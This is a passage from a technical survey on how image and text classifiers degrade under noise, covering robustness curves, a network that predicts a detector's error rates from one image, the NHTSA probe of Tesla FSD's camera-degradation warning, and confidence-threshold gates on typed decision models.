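Plotting error across a range of noise levels before a system goes into use describes the decline more systematically. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) repeatedly add Gaussian noise to the test inputs at each noise level σ and record the error each time. They then divide the 95th percentile of these errors by the error on clean inputs. A robustness curve plots this ratio against σ, which is measured in standard deviations of each input feature and runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

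They fitted the curves to the Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

Here d and a are the lower and upper limits, b sets the steepness, and c is the noise level at which the error grows fastest. The knee, where the curve bends most, comes before c. Below the knee the error rises slowly and almost linearly, and well above c it levels off because the network's answers depend little on its inputs.

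Levene and Harris tested five data sets, of which only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, consists of images. Their MNIST network classified 97.9% of clean images correctly. With noise on every pixel, the fitted error was 1.2 times the clean level at σ = 0.1, about 3 times at 0.2, 7 times at 0.3 and 17 times at 0.5. The rise is steep but has no single breaking point. The error had doubled by σ = 0.15, but the knee of the error curve came at 0.19, where the error was 2.8 times the clean level. An alarm set at the knee would therefore go off late. With noise on only a quarter of the pixels, the knee came first, at σ = 0.33, and the error doubled at 0.46.

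These ratios are hard to compare between tasks because they use the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. By the paper's definition, a network that spreads its probability evenly over ten digits scores 0.45, which is 33 times the MNIST network's clean error of 0.0137 and close to the fitted upper limit of 31. For a heart-disease classifier that was right 85% of the time on clean data, an even guess between two answers scores only 2.4 times the clean error, and the fitted limit was 2.2. Doubling the error therefore leaves the digit classifier nearly as good as before but brings the heart-disease classifier close to guessing. The Brier score also rises when a network loses confidence without changing its answer, so it can rise before accuracy falls.

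Measuring the curve requires labelled data, but an operator can often use it without labels. They can estimate sensor noise from the image itself, for instance from the scatter in patches that should be uniform, much as a CFAR receiver estimates the background from neighbouring cells, and then read the expected error at that noise level off the curve. This works only for the kind of noise and the trained network used to measure the curve.

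Levene and Harris also define a label-free measure that compares the network's output on an input with its output on a noisier copy. It measures instability, so it could miss a network that gives steady, wrong answers because its inputs are already mostly noise.

Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, summarize a similar curve by its midpoint noise level, at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its best value to the level of guessing. They added noise inside the network rather than to the image, to imitate imprecise analogue chips. Training networks with this noise raised the midpoint substantially. Some networks learned to push the values at a noisy layer into two well-separated groups. These networks lost at most 10 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, even when the noise multiplied those values by random factors with a standard deviation of up to 10 billion. This result applies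 to noise at a single layer, but it shows that the amount of noise alone does not determine when a network fails.

### Earlier theory, ImageNet-C and what followed

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi explained why classifiers tolerate so much random noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018). Let r be the distance from an image to the nearest point at which the classifier's answer changes. An attacker who knows the direction to that point needs a change of size r. Random noise has no preferred direction, so in an image made of d numbers only about 1/√d of its length falls along that direction. The noise must therefore be about √d times as large as r before it is likely to change the answer. For a 32 × 32 colour image √d is about 55, and for a 384 × 384 one it is about 665. They proved the result for linear classifiers and extended it to networks whose decision boundaries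 are nearly flat close to the image. Experiments on deep networks agreed with the predictions.

The theory also explains how average accuracy can decline gradually even though individual images fail fairly abruptly. If an image lies at distance r from a flat boundary and each pixel value receives noise of standard deviation σ, the chance of a changed answer is 1 − Φ(r/σ). This chance rises from 0.1% to 5% with less than a doubling of σ. But r differs from image to image, so images fail at different noise levels and average accuracy declines more slowly.

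In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as JPEG compression to ImageNet test pictures, each at five intensities. It became the standard test of robustness. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) explain that ImageNet-C no longer works well for models trained on pictures collected from the web, because those models have already seen blurred and compressed images. The average accuracy of the models they tested on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% and fell little from the mildest intensity to the strongest.

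Li and colleagues' replacement, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as mosaics of other pictures and patches that hide the object. Accuracy declines faster on these. This is partly by design, because they chose the five intensities so that performance would fall gradually from nearly perfect to guessing. The best models now match or beat the best of 19 human volunteers.

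To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, Li and colleagues trained one large model further on the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on pictures redrawn as vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on pictures covered with stickers, so most of the original loss on the vertical lines came from unfamiliarity, not missing information. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), adding noise to as little as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images also substantially improved accuracy on noisy test images. Retraining a classifier can therefore change the noise level at which it fails, and an old robustness curve then no longer applies.

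Researchers have since extended these tests to models that handle both images and text. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bao and colleagues on CLIP, which represents pictures and captions as points in a shared space. As they damaged the pictures more heavily, the points moved closer together, both between classes and within each class. An operator could track this contraction without labels, but a run of very similar pictures would also cause it.

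*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) measured how much damaged pictures reduce the accuracy of vision-language models answering questions about images. The most harmful kind of damage lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma3-12B by 8.9 percentage points at low severity, 9.6 at medium and 9.9 at high. For InternVL3.5-4B, the drops were 5.6, 9.6 and 11.1 points. Neither model's accuracy collapsed suddenly within the range tested, but most of Gemma3-12B's loss appeared at the mildest setting, so a test at high severity alone would have been a poor guide to when the decline began. Higher severity also does not always cause a larger drop. Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy by 8.9 points at low severity but only 4.6 at medium.

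## An object detector that estimates its own error rates from one image

An operator can read a detector's expected error off a robustness curve only if they know what kind of damage an image has suffered and how much. Street camera images can be degraded by fog, motion blur and heavy compression, sometimes together, and nobody labels the damage. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, trained a small network that doesn't need this information. It checks the reliability of a monitor, in this case an object detector, by predicting the detector's error rates at every threshold from a single unlabelled image.

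An object detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a score. Becker and colleagues used YOLOv10-Nano, a small, fast detector, without changing it, and looked only at its boxes for people. Their pictures came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects.

### The training target

The researchers first measured the detector's performance on labelled photographs. They damaged each photograph in 17 ways, including noise, blur, fog, JPEG compression and pixelation, at the three strongest of five severities, which gave 52 versions of each photograph including the clean original. A detected box counted as correct if its overlap with a labelled person's box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The researchers then varied the threshold from 0 to 1 and recorded the TPR, the number of false positives per image, the precision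 and the FPR at each setting.

The usual FPR cannot be computed for a photograph because any empty rectangle could be a harmless case, so there is no countable set of them. Becker and colleagues instead divided the number of false positives at each threshold by the number at a threshold of 0.001, the lowest score they stored.

They pooled the three severities of each kind of damage, which gave 18 conditions including the clean one. Every image in a condition has the same training target, the curves measured over the whole condition. Given one picture with glass blur, the network should estimate how the detector performs on glass-blurred pictures in general.

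The network's input is a summary of the detector's internal activations on the picture, taken from three of its layers. It never receives the name of the condition. If z is this summary and B_w(τ) stands for the curves of condition w at threshold τ, the prediction that minimises the squared error is

B̂(τ) = Σ_w p(w | z) B_w(τ),

an average of the 18 sets of curves, weighted by how probable each condition is given the picture. A picture that could equally well contain two kinds of noise gets a prediction halfway between their curves, which does little harm if the curves are similar. A picture that reveals nothing about its condition gets the average of all of them.

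### Why the threshold stays on the axis

A ROC curve does not show which score threshold produces each pair of TPR and FPR. If all scores rise by the same amount, as in the bell-curve example, the right threshold changes but the curve stays the same, so a network that predicted only the curve could not be used to set the threshold. Becker and colleagues instead predict all four quantities as functions of the threshold. Plotting one quantity against another gives the ROC or precision-recall curve, with the threshold known at each point.

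The network outputs values at 16 evenly spaced thresholds, and a smooth curve joins them. The network's design prevents the TPR, the FPR and the number of false positives from rising as the threshold rises.

To read off an operating point, the researchers compute the F1-score at every threshold from the predicted curves:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR).

They then choose the threshold with the highest F1. An operator with other priorities could use the same predictions, without retraining, to choose the threshold with the highest TPR that gives at most 0.1 false positives per image.

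### How far the best threshold moves

The table shows seven of the 18 conditions. The clean threshold, 0.264, is the one that worked best on clean validation images.

| Condition | Best threshold | F1 at clean threshold | F1 at predicted threshold | F1 at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.272 | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.863 |
| Fog | 0.277 | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.811 |
| Snow | 0.177 | 0.664 | 0.674 | 0.675 |
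| JPEG compression | 0.161 | 0.516 | 0.537 | 0.538 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.113 | 0.441 | 0.484 | 0.486 |
| Glass blur | 0.079 | 0.518 | 0.585 | 0.586 |
| Pixelation | 0.048 | 0.354 | 0.410 | 0.410 |

The detector's best threshold falls from about 0.27 on clean images to about 0.05 under pixelation, whereas a radar receiver's threshold rises with the noise.

Part of the fall in the best threshold follows from the choice of F1. F1 equals twice the number of correct boxes, divided by the number of flagged boxes plus the number of people present. Lowering the threshold to admit one more box, with probability p of being correct, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2p is larger than the current F1. If scores were true probabilities, the best threshold would be half the best F1, or 0.43 on clean images and 0.21 under pixelation. The actual threshold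 fell more than fivefold, so pixelation also lowers scores relative to the real chance that a box is correct.

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that the performance of four detectors fell steadily, with no sudden drop, as the severity of mixed damage increased.

### A small gain

The predicted precision-recall curves differed from the measured ones by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for a baseline that always predicts the average curve. To test whether this helps in practice, Becker and colleagues applied the predicted threshold to each of 85,800 test images. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 18 conditions, which gives each condition equal weight.

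| Threshold | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Clean threshold for every image | 0.6407 |
| One lower threshold (0.175) for every image | 0.6536 |
| Threshold predicted from each image | 0.6604 |
| Oracle: best threshold for each condition, found with test labels | 0.6620 |

The network recovers 93% of the gap between the clean threshold and the oracle, but that gap is only 0.021. A single lower threshold, which doesn't need the network at run time, recovers 61% of it. When the researchers pooled all the boxes instead of averaging over conditions, the network scored 0.6622 and the single lower threshold scored 0.6617, a difference that could be due to chance.

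Compared with the clean threshold, the predicted thresholds raised the TPR from 51% to 57% but lowered precision from 89% to 80% and more than doubled false positives, from 0.15 to 0.33 per image.

Adjusting the threshold recovers little of the performance that the detector loses on damaged images. At the clean threshold, F1 is 0.862 on clean images and averages 0.628 over the 17 kinds of damage. Using the ideal threshold for each kind raises that average to 0.650, which recovers about a tenth of the loss. The rest is lost because the damage removes signal, as in the bell-curve example. Once pixelation has made a person look like the background, the person's box scores no higher than many false ones, so any threshold low enough to keep that box also keeps those false ones. The predicted curves may therefore be more useful as a warning than as a way to set the threshold. For example, a predicted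 best F1 of 0.4 is a reason to slow a car down, whatever threshold its detector uses.

False-alarm limits were harder to keep. With a cap of 0.1 false positives per image, thresholds taken straight from the predicted curves exceeded the cap in about 10 of the 18 conditions. Adding a safety factor, set on labelled validation images, kept all 18 within the cap. The true-positive rate with these corrected thresholds was 46.2%, compared with 43.8% for a single fixed threshold strict enough for the worst condition. On two larger detectors with a cap of 0.2, the corrected thresholds still exceeded the cap in about 4 and 6 conditions, mostly by less than a tenth.

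*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a simpler way to adjust the threshold. The method measures how likely an image is to be of good quality and lowers the threshold along a fixed S-shaped curve as that likelihood falls. It needs no error curves, but it assumes that image quality and detector performance rise and fall together. Becker and colleagues point out that images of similar quality can affect a detector differently.

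Researchers who compare detectors often keep the threshold fixed on purpose. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detection for aerial search and rescue, sets each model's threshold on clean data and keeps it across 28 conditions, because a rescue team commits to a threshold before a mission. It also reports a score that doesn't depend on a threshold, since a fixed threshold can exaggerate a failure. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two earlier studies that also used thresholds from familiar data on shifted data. In one, the detector's errors at its chosen threshold were mostly misses. In the other, recalibration made the scores more trustworthy in fog, but the detector still located objects less well. Neither method guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions.

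### What one image reveals

The network identifies the condition an image comes from but learns little about the image itself. Giving every image in a condition the same averaged threshold worked as well as giving each image its own (0.6607 against 0.6604). Averaging the predictions over 32 images from one condition reduced the precision-recall error from 0.053 to 0.044, and adding more images barely helped.

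The network predicted error much better when it could use the detector's internal activations. With them, its own error, averaged over three kinds of curve, was 0.044. When Becker and colleagues gave it 41 summary figures of the box scores instead, its error was 0.109, close to the 0.121 of the average-curve baseline. An alarm that uses only a stream of scores may lose as much information. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) also found that internal features helped pick out a detector's wrong boxes, in 15 of 16 test conditions. They improved the estimated probabilities of error much less often, in 4 of the 16 by one measure, so they were better for ranking boxes by risk than for estimating an error rate.

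### Where a lookup table does as well

Because there are only 18 conditions, a simpler method is also possible. Becker and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the condition, then blended the stored curves according to the classifier's probabilities. Unlike the network, this lookup needs condition names during training. It reproduced the curves more accurately, with an average error of 0.026 against the network's 0.044, and its macro F1 was 0.6608. The classifier identified the right condition for only 76% of images, but it tended to confuse conditions with fairly similar curves.

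Intermediate strengths seemed a better test for a network that predicts continuous curves, so the researchers trained on severities 1, 3 and 5 and tested on 2 and 4. They wrote down beforehand their prediction that the network would beat the lookup, but its error was slightly higher (0.0557 versus 0.0549), even though it now used 32 thresholds instead of 16.

Another experiment used damage strengths from a continuous range and combined kinds of damage in pairs. Both methods were trained on 307 conditions and tested on 710 new ones.

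| New conditions | Number | Network's curve error | Lookup's curve error | Share where the network is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of damage, new strength | 60 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 2% |
| Familiar pair, new strengths | 234 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 41% |
| Pair never combined in training | 416 | 0.081 | 0.087 | 49% |

Even on unfamiliar pairs, the network was better in only about half the conditions. Its average error was lower because it made fewer large errors. The effect on F1 was about 0.001.

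The network's predictions are riskier to trust on kinds of damage absent from training. When the researchers left out Gaussian noise, the network still predicted its precision-recall curve fairly well, with an error of 0.085 compared with 0.229 for the average-curve baseline, probably because similar kinds of noise remained in the training set. When they left out glass blur, the network's error was 0.161, worse than the baseline's 0.099, so a reliability check of this kind can also fail without warning.

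One failure came from the spacing of the network's 16 thresholds, the first two of which are 0 and 0.067. For a larger detector, YOLO11-m, the best threshold under pixelation was about 0.005, which falls between them. The network chose 0 for more than 99% of pixelated images, and the detector produced about 1.8 false positives per image.

Becker and colleagues also tried real driving images from BDD100K. For vehicles, daytime rain and snow changed the detector's curves about as little as drawing a new sample did, but night changed them a lot. New networks trained on combinations of scene and time of day had a curve error of 0.031 for vehicles, against 0.068 for the average-curve baseline, 0.037 for brightness alone and 0.024 for the lookup. The gain in F1 over a fixed threshold was 0.005. The network may partly be detecting the scene itself, since city streets and motorways differ in the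 size and number of objects they contain.

### Estimating a single accuracy figure

An older line of work estimates one number, usually accuracy, from a batch of unlabelled inputs. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, which is too high when the model is overconfident. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of its labelled validation images. ATC sets a threshold so that the classifier's confidence is below it on 10% of those images. If its confidence is below the same threshold on 25% of a new, unlabelled batch, ATC estimates its accuracy at 75%.

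In tests, ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The ATC paper also proves that no method can work for every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled inputs can be consistent with different error rates. ATC works when the link between low confidence and error still holds after the shift.

Later tests show how often that link fails. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, trained neural radar detectors on single recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, and tested each on 70 others. They averaged the estimation error within bands of true error rate and then across bands, so that the many ordinary cases didn't outweigh the rare ones with high error rates. ATC was off by 27 percentage points and average confidence by 32. Both understated the error rate most when the detector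 performed worst, when an operator most needs the estimate.

The paper's own method was off by 3.8 points, and a refined version by 2.2. The method compares the detector's outputs over a batch with the mix of labels in the training data. If 10% of training cells held targets, the true share is still 10%, and the detector now reports targets in 40%, at least 30% of its answers must be wrong. Assuming that the true share hasn't changed is a serious limit for many monitors, because a real surge in targets would look like a loss of accuracy. A confident detector that missed as many targets as it falsely reported would also look accurate.

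*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's mean average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes and then keeps the best. The method measures how well the kept boxes agree with the discarded ones, and uses labelled, artificially damaged datasets to convert this agreement into an estimate. For pedestrians, its typical error was 3.6 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence and 6.6 for ATC. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) still uses ATC's central rule to set its threshold.

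Accuracy is also the easiest figure to estimate. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) extends ATC and similar methods by calibrating each class separately. On three image-classification tasks, the combined method's estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy, 8.1 for AUROC and 14.8 for F1. The average errors were largest for the two metrics that matter most when monitoring for rare events, at 15.8 points for the TPR and 24.1 for precision.

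### Estimating a ROC curve without labels

Methods that recover the ROC curve or its area need stronger assumptions. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) estimates the whole curve for a new population by assuming that only the mix of groups and labels has changed. Noise breaks that assumption because it changes the inputs.

*AUCp* (2026) gives a formula for the area that compares new, unlabelled scores with the scores of known harmless cases. Let A be the chance that a random new input outscores a known harmless one, and ρ the share of new inputs that are harmless. If harmless scores have not changed, a harmless newcomer outscores an old harmless case half the time, so

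A = (1 − ρ) × AUROC + 0.5ρ,

and an operator who knows ρ can solve for the AUROC. This can work when harmful cases are common. In the chatbot example, with 100 harmful requests in 100,000, halving the signal lowers the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.856 but lowers A only from 0.50048 to 0.50036. If all scores rose by just a hundredth of a standard deviation, the formula would return an AUROC of 3.8, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

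Labelling a few examples removes much of this difficulty. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) combines a small labelled sample with a larger unlabelled one to estimate the TPR, FPR and AUROC. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample when a shift may have changed the relationship between confidence and correctness.

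## Tesla's camera-degradation warning and the US safety investigation

Millions of cars on American roads already have a reliability check for poor camera images. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes under a human driver's supervision, and it detects vehicles and pedestrians using only cameras. Glare, fog and airborne dust can obscure the cameras' view, so Tesla built a degradation detection system that is meant to recognise such conditions and alert the driver.

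The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 that now centres on whether Tesla's camera-degradation warning works. NHTSA's filings up to August 2026 contain no finding of a defect.

### From one crash to 3.2 million cars

The fatal crash behind the case happened on Interstate 17 in Arizona in November 2023. After two vehicles collided, two people got out of a third, a Toyota, to help with traffic control. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and killed one of them, a 71-year-old woman, according to the police statement that KQED reported. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* adds that the Tesla was using FSD and that blinding sun glare had caused the earlier collision. Police say the crash happened just after 5 p.m. on 27 November, while NHTSA lists it as 28 November,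 perhaps because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Coordinated Universal Time.

Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes that happened after vehicles using FSD drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One killed the pedestrian in Arizona, and another injured someone.

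On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with six more incidents under review. The totals were still one death and one injury. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* mentions two injury crashes besides the fatal one, but NHTSA's count of two "injury incidents" appears to include the death.

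The investigation's focus had also narrowed. In 2024 NHTSA described the problem as FSD's engineering controls failing to react appropriately to poor visibility. By 2026 the alleged defect was that the degradation detection system failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due on 12 August. Its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and efforts to reduce false alarms. The investigation could lead to a recall or be closed without one. Tesla has twice recalled FSD under pressure from NHTSA, as KQED notes, but the agency also closed an investigation into "phantom braking", in which Teslas slowed suddenly for no visible reason. The Brake Report (2026) lists 45 reported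 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026.

### What happened in the nine crashes

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

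A label-free check could look for vehicles that FSD loses track of. If FSD has followed a car for several seconds and the car vanishes without turning off or changing lanes, something is probably wrong with the images. If FSD never detected the vehicle, its output looks the same as on an empty road, so the check has to recognise the poor visibility directly.

Tesla concluded that the updated system, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. That does not mean it would have prevented them, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver reacts in time. Nine crashes are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

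The reported crashes are not a random sample. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. When NHTSA (2025) opened a separate audit of late crash reports, Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

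Even complete crash reports would not show how often the warning works. A timely alert on a foggy road usually leads to no crash and therefore no report, so the nine cases include only failures, and calculating a TPR requires successes too. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) requests the missing counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the system, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, along with their thresholds.

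### Tesla's case for relying on the driver

Tesla says FSD requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary. On this view, the driver should already be watching the road when visibility worsens, and the alert is an additional safeguard. In April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it says eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. In April 2026, according to Transport Topics, executives said Tesla had changed the cameras on older vehicles and was still working with the regulator. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update to the degradation detection system or which vehicles had it.

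The weak point in Tesla's argument is that drivers may not know they need to intervene. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that avoiding the hazard was up to them. In its July letter, NHTSA quotes Tesla's public statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this implies more capability than the system has. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had already emailed Tesla with the concern that encouraging drowsy people to use FSD could make drivers rely on it too much.

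Glare also blinds human drivers, as in the earlier Arizona collision, and NHTSA's summaries do not compare FSD's crash rate in poor visibility with theirs. Even a system that crashes less often than people do could have a defective warning.

### How early a warning must come

Suppose a car is travelling at 65 miles per hour, or 29 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle. An attentive driver takes 2.5 seconds to notice the alert, understand it and brake, and the car then slows by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. If v is the speed, r the reaction time and a the deceleration, the car needs a distance of

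vr + v²/(2a)

to stop. That is 73 metres before the brakes act and 60 metres afterwards, 133 in total. At a constant 65 miles per hour the car would cover this in 4.6 seconds, so an alert any later than that cannot prevent the collision by braking alone. The table adds a distracted driver who takes 4 seconds to react.

| Alert before impact | Distance to the obstacle | Impact speed, 2.5-second reaction | Impact speed, 4-second reaction |
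|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 29 m | 65 mph | 65 mph |
| 3 seconds | 87 m | 57 mph | 65 mph |
| 4 seconds | 116 m | 34 mph | 65 mph |
| 5 seconds | 145 m | 0 | 47 mph |
| 6 seconds | 174 m | 0 | 12 mph |
| 7 seconds | 203 m | 0 | 0 |

An alert one second before impact is useless unless the driver can swerve, so a reliability check for a car should count it as a miss. Suppose a check faces 100 dangerous episodes and alerts the driver at least five seconds ahead in 60, less than five seconds ahead in 35, and never in 5. Its true positive rate is 95% by the usual definition but 60% if an alert must leave five seconds to act. NHTSA likewise asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

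The system could also respond without waiting for the driver. If the car braked half a second after recognising the problem, it would need 75 metres to stop instead of 133. Slowing gradually as visibility worsens would shorten the stopping distance further. NHTSA asks whether the car brakes or slows before it hands over control.

### Why alerts come late

A check can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but waiting leaves the driver less time to react. Suppose the check produces independent readings of the visibility, and a single reading separates good conditions from bad ones with a d' of 1, which is poor. Averaging n readings shrinks the random scatter by a factor of √n, so d' becomes √n. To catch 95% of bad conditions with a false positive rate of 0.1% per decision, the check needs a d' of about 4.7, which takes 23 readings. At ten readings per second, that is 2.3 seconds,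 or 67 metres of road. Real video would probably take longer because consecutive frames are too similar to give independent readings.

Accepting an FPR of 1% reduces the requirement to 16 readings. The alert then comes 0.7 seconds sooner, so the car travels 20 metres less before it, but there are ten times as many false alarms.

False alerts add up across a large fleet. Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy said on the April 2026 earnings call, transcribed by EVwire (2026), that customers' cars had driven close to 10 billion miles on FSD. One false alert per 1,000 miles would have produced about 10 million over that distance. Drivers who see many false alerts may stop responding to real ones, so Tesla has a reason to make the system less sensitive. NHTSA has asked about every update since April 2023 intended to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and about any effect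 on the rate of misses.

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the regulator wants to see Tesla's reasons for the change and any studies behind it. If a silent yellow message takes one second longer to notice, the car travels another 29 metres before the driver reacts, even if the system detects the degradation just as quickly.

### Poor images and missed hazards

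A degradation check is useful only if its signal predicts the driving system's errors, and image quality predicts them imperfectly. A dim or rain-streaked picture may still contain everything FSD needs, and glare may obscure the one vehicle that matters in a picture that is otherwise sharp. A car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, seen from 100 metres by a camera with a field of view of 50 by 38 degrees, fills only about one two-thousandth of the picture. Glare over the car would hardly change the picture's average sharpness or contrast.

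NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. The agency notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with some light sources.

The danger from a given loss of visibility also depends on speed. If fog reduces the distance at which FSD can detect a stationary car to 80 metres, the attentive driver can stop in time at 30 miles per hour, which takes 46 metres, but not at 65 miles per hour, which takes 133 metres. A check that scores only the image would treat both situations alike. A better rule would estimate the detection distance and warn when it falls below the stopping distance plus a margin. The July letter asks for the figures this rule requires, which are the maximum distances at which the cameras detect and classify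 objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Becker and colleagues' network, which estimates a detector's error rates from one image, comes closer to this rule than a quality score does, but it predicts errors over a whole set of photographs, not the distance at which a car becomes detectable.

To test an image-quality signal, engineers have to compare it with actual driving errors. Suppose they replay 1,000 recorded stretches of road and find that FSD detected an obstacle too late on 50 of them. A check that flags the 200 stretches with the worst image quality might include 15 of those 50. Its TPR would be 30% and its FPR 19%, only slightly better than flagging a fifth of the stretches at random, even if the images in every flagged stretch really were poor. The recordings can supply many of the labels, because an obstacle that was invisible at 150 metres may be obvious at 30, and engineers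 can then check how early FSD detected it.

The relationship can also change when Tesla improves the cameras. If photon-counting lets FSD detect vehicles through glare that used to hide them, a threshold set for the older software will trigger warnings in conditions that are no longer dangerous. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of its failsafe systems because of photon-counting.

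A second kind of sensor would provide evidence that does not depend on the cameras. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, glare, fog and dust have little effect on radar, so a radar echo from a vehicle that the cameras miss could reveal their failure without labels. Tesla began removing radar in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. That could be true on clear days, when radar might add more errors through spurious echoes than it removes, but false in fog. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek expects it to show that radar catches hazards that cameras miss, but only the title is public.

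## A text classifier whose accuracy guarantee fails on typing errors

Operators of some text classifiers can guarantee accuracy in advance by choosing a threshold at which at least 95% of the answers the software acts on are correct. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested how well such guarantees hold, first on text like that used to set the threshold and then on text with typing errors.

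### Models that choose among options

The study covers two typed decision models, Jev and Laya. This kind of classifier, which appeared in 2026, takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers in words, and returns a probability for each answer without generating any text. The company TypeSafe AI sells Jev through an online interface, and anyone can download Laya's weights.

Both developers train their models to be calibrated, so about 90% of the answers given a probability of 0.9 should be correct. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) calls TypeSafe's method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy et al., 2026) found Jev's choice probabilities well calibrated across 37 datasets.

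Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* gives the example of a shop whose software uses Jev to check whether a customer's message requests a refund. The software goes ahead if the confidence is above a threshold the developer chooses, such as 85%.

Brom built most of the tests from MASSIVE, a public collection of the same short requests in 52 language versions. For each of 2,000 requests, Brom wrote a multiple-choice question with the correct purpose of the request and four wrong ones. The correct purpose of "open temperature", for example, is a weather query. Brom used the first 1,000 requests to choose thresholds and reported results on the other 1,000. Jev classified about 95% of the Portuguese requests and 96% of the English ones correctly. Laya as released classified 73% and 82% correctly. Brom also trained Laya further on 11,274 Portuguese requests, and this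 fine-tuned Laya reached 97% in both languages.

### Acting only on confident answers

A gate accepts the model's top answer when the probability the model gives it, called the confidence, is at or above a threshold, and passes every other case to a person. Statisticians call this selective prediction, and Brom traces the idea of abstaining when confidence is low to a 1970 paper by C. Chow. Unlike the monitors described so far, the gate flags low scores. Its coverage is the share of cases the model decides alone.

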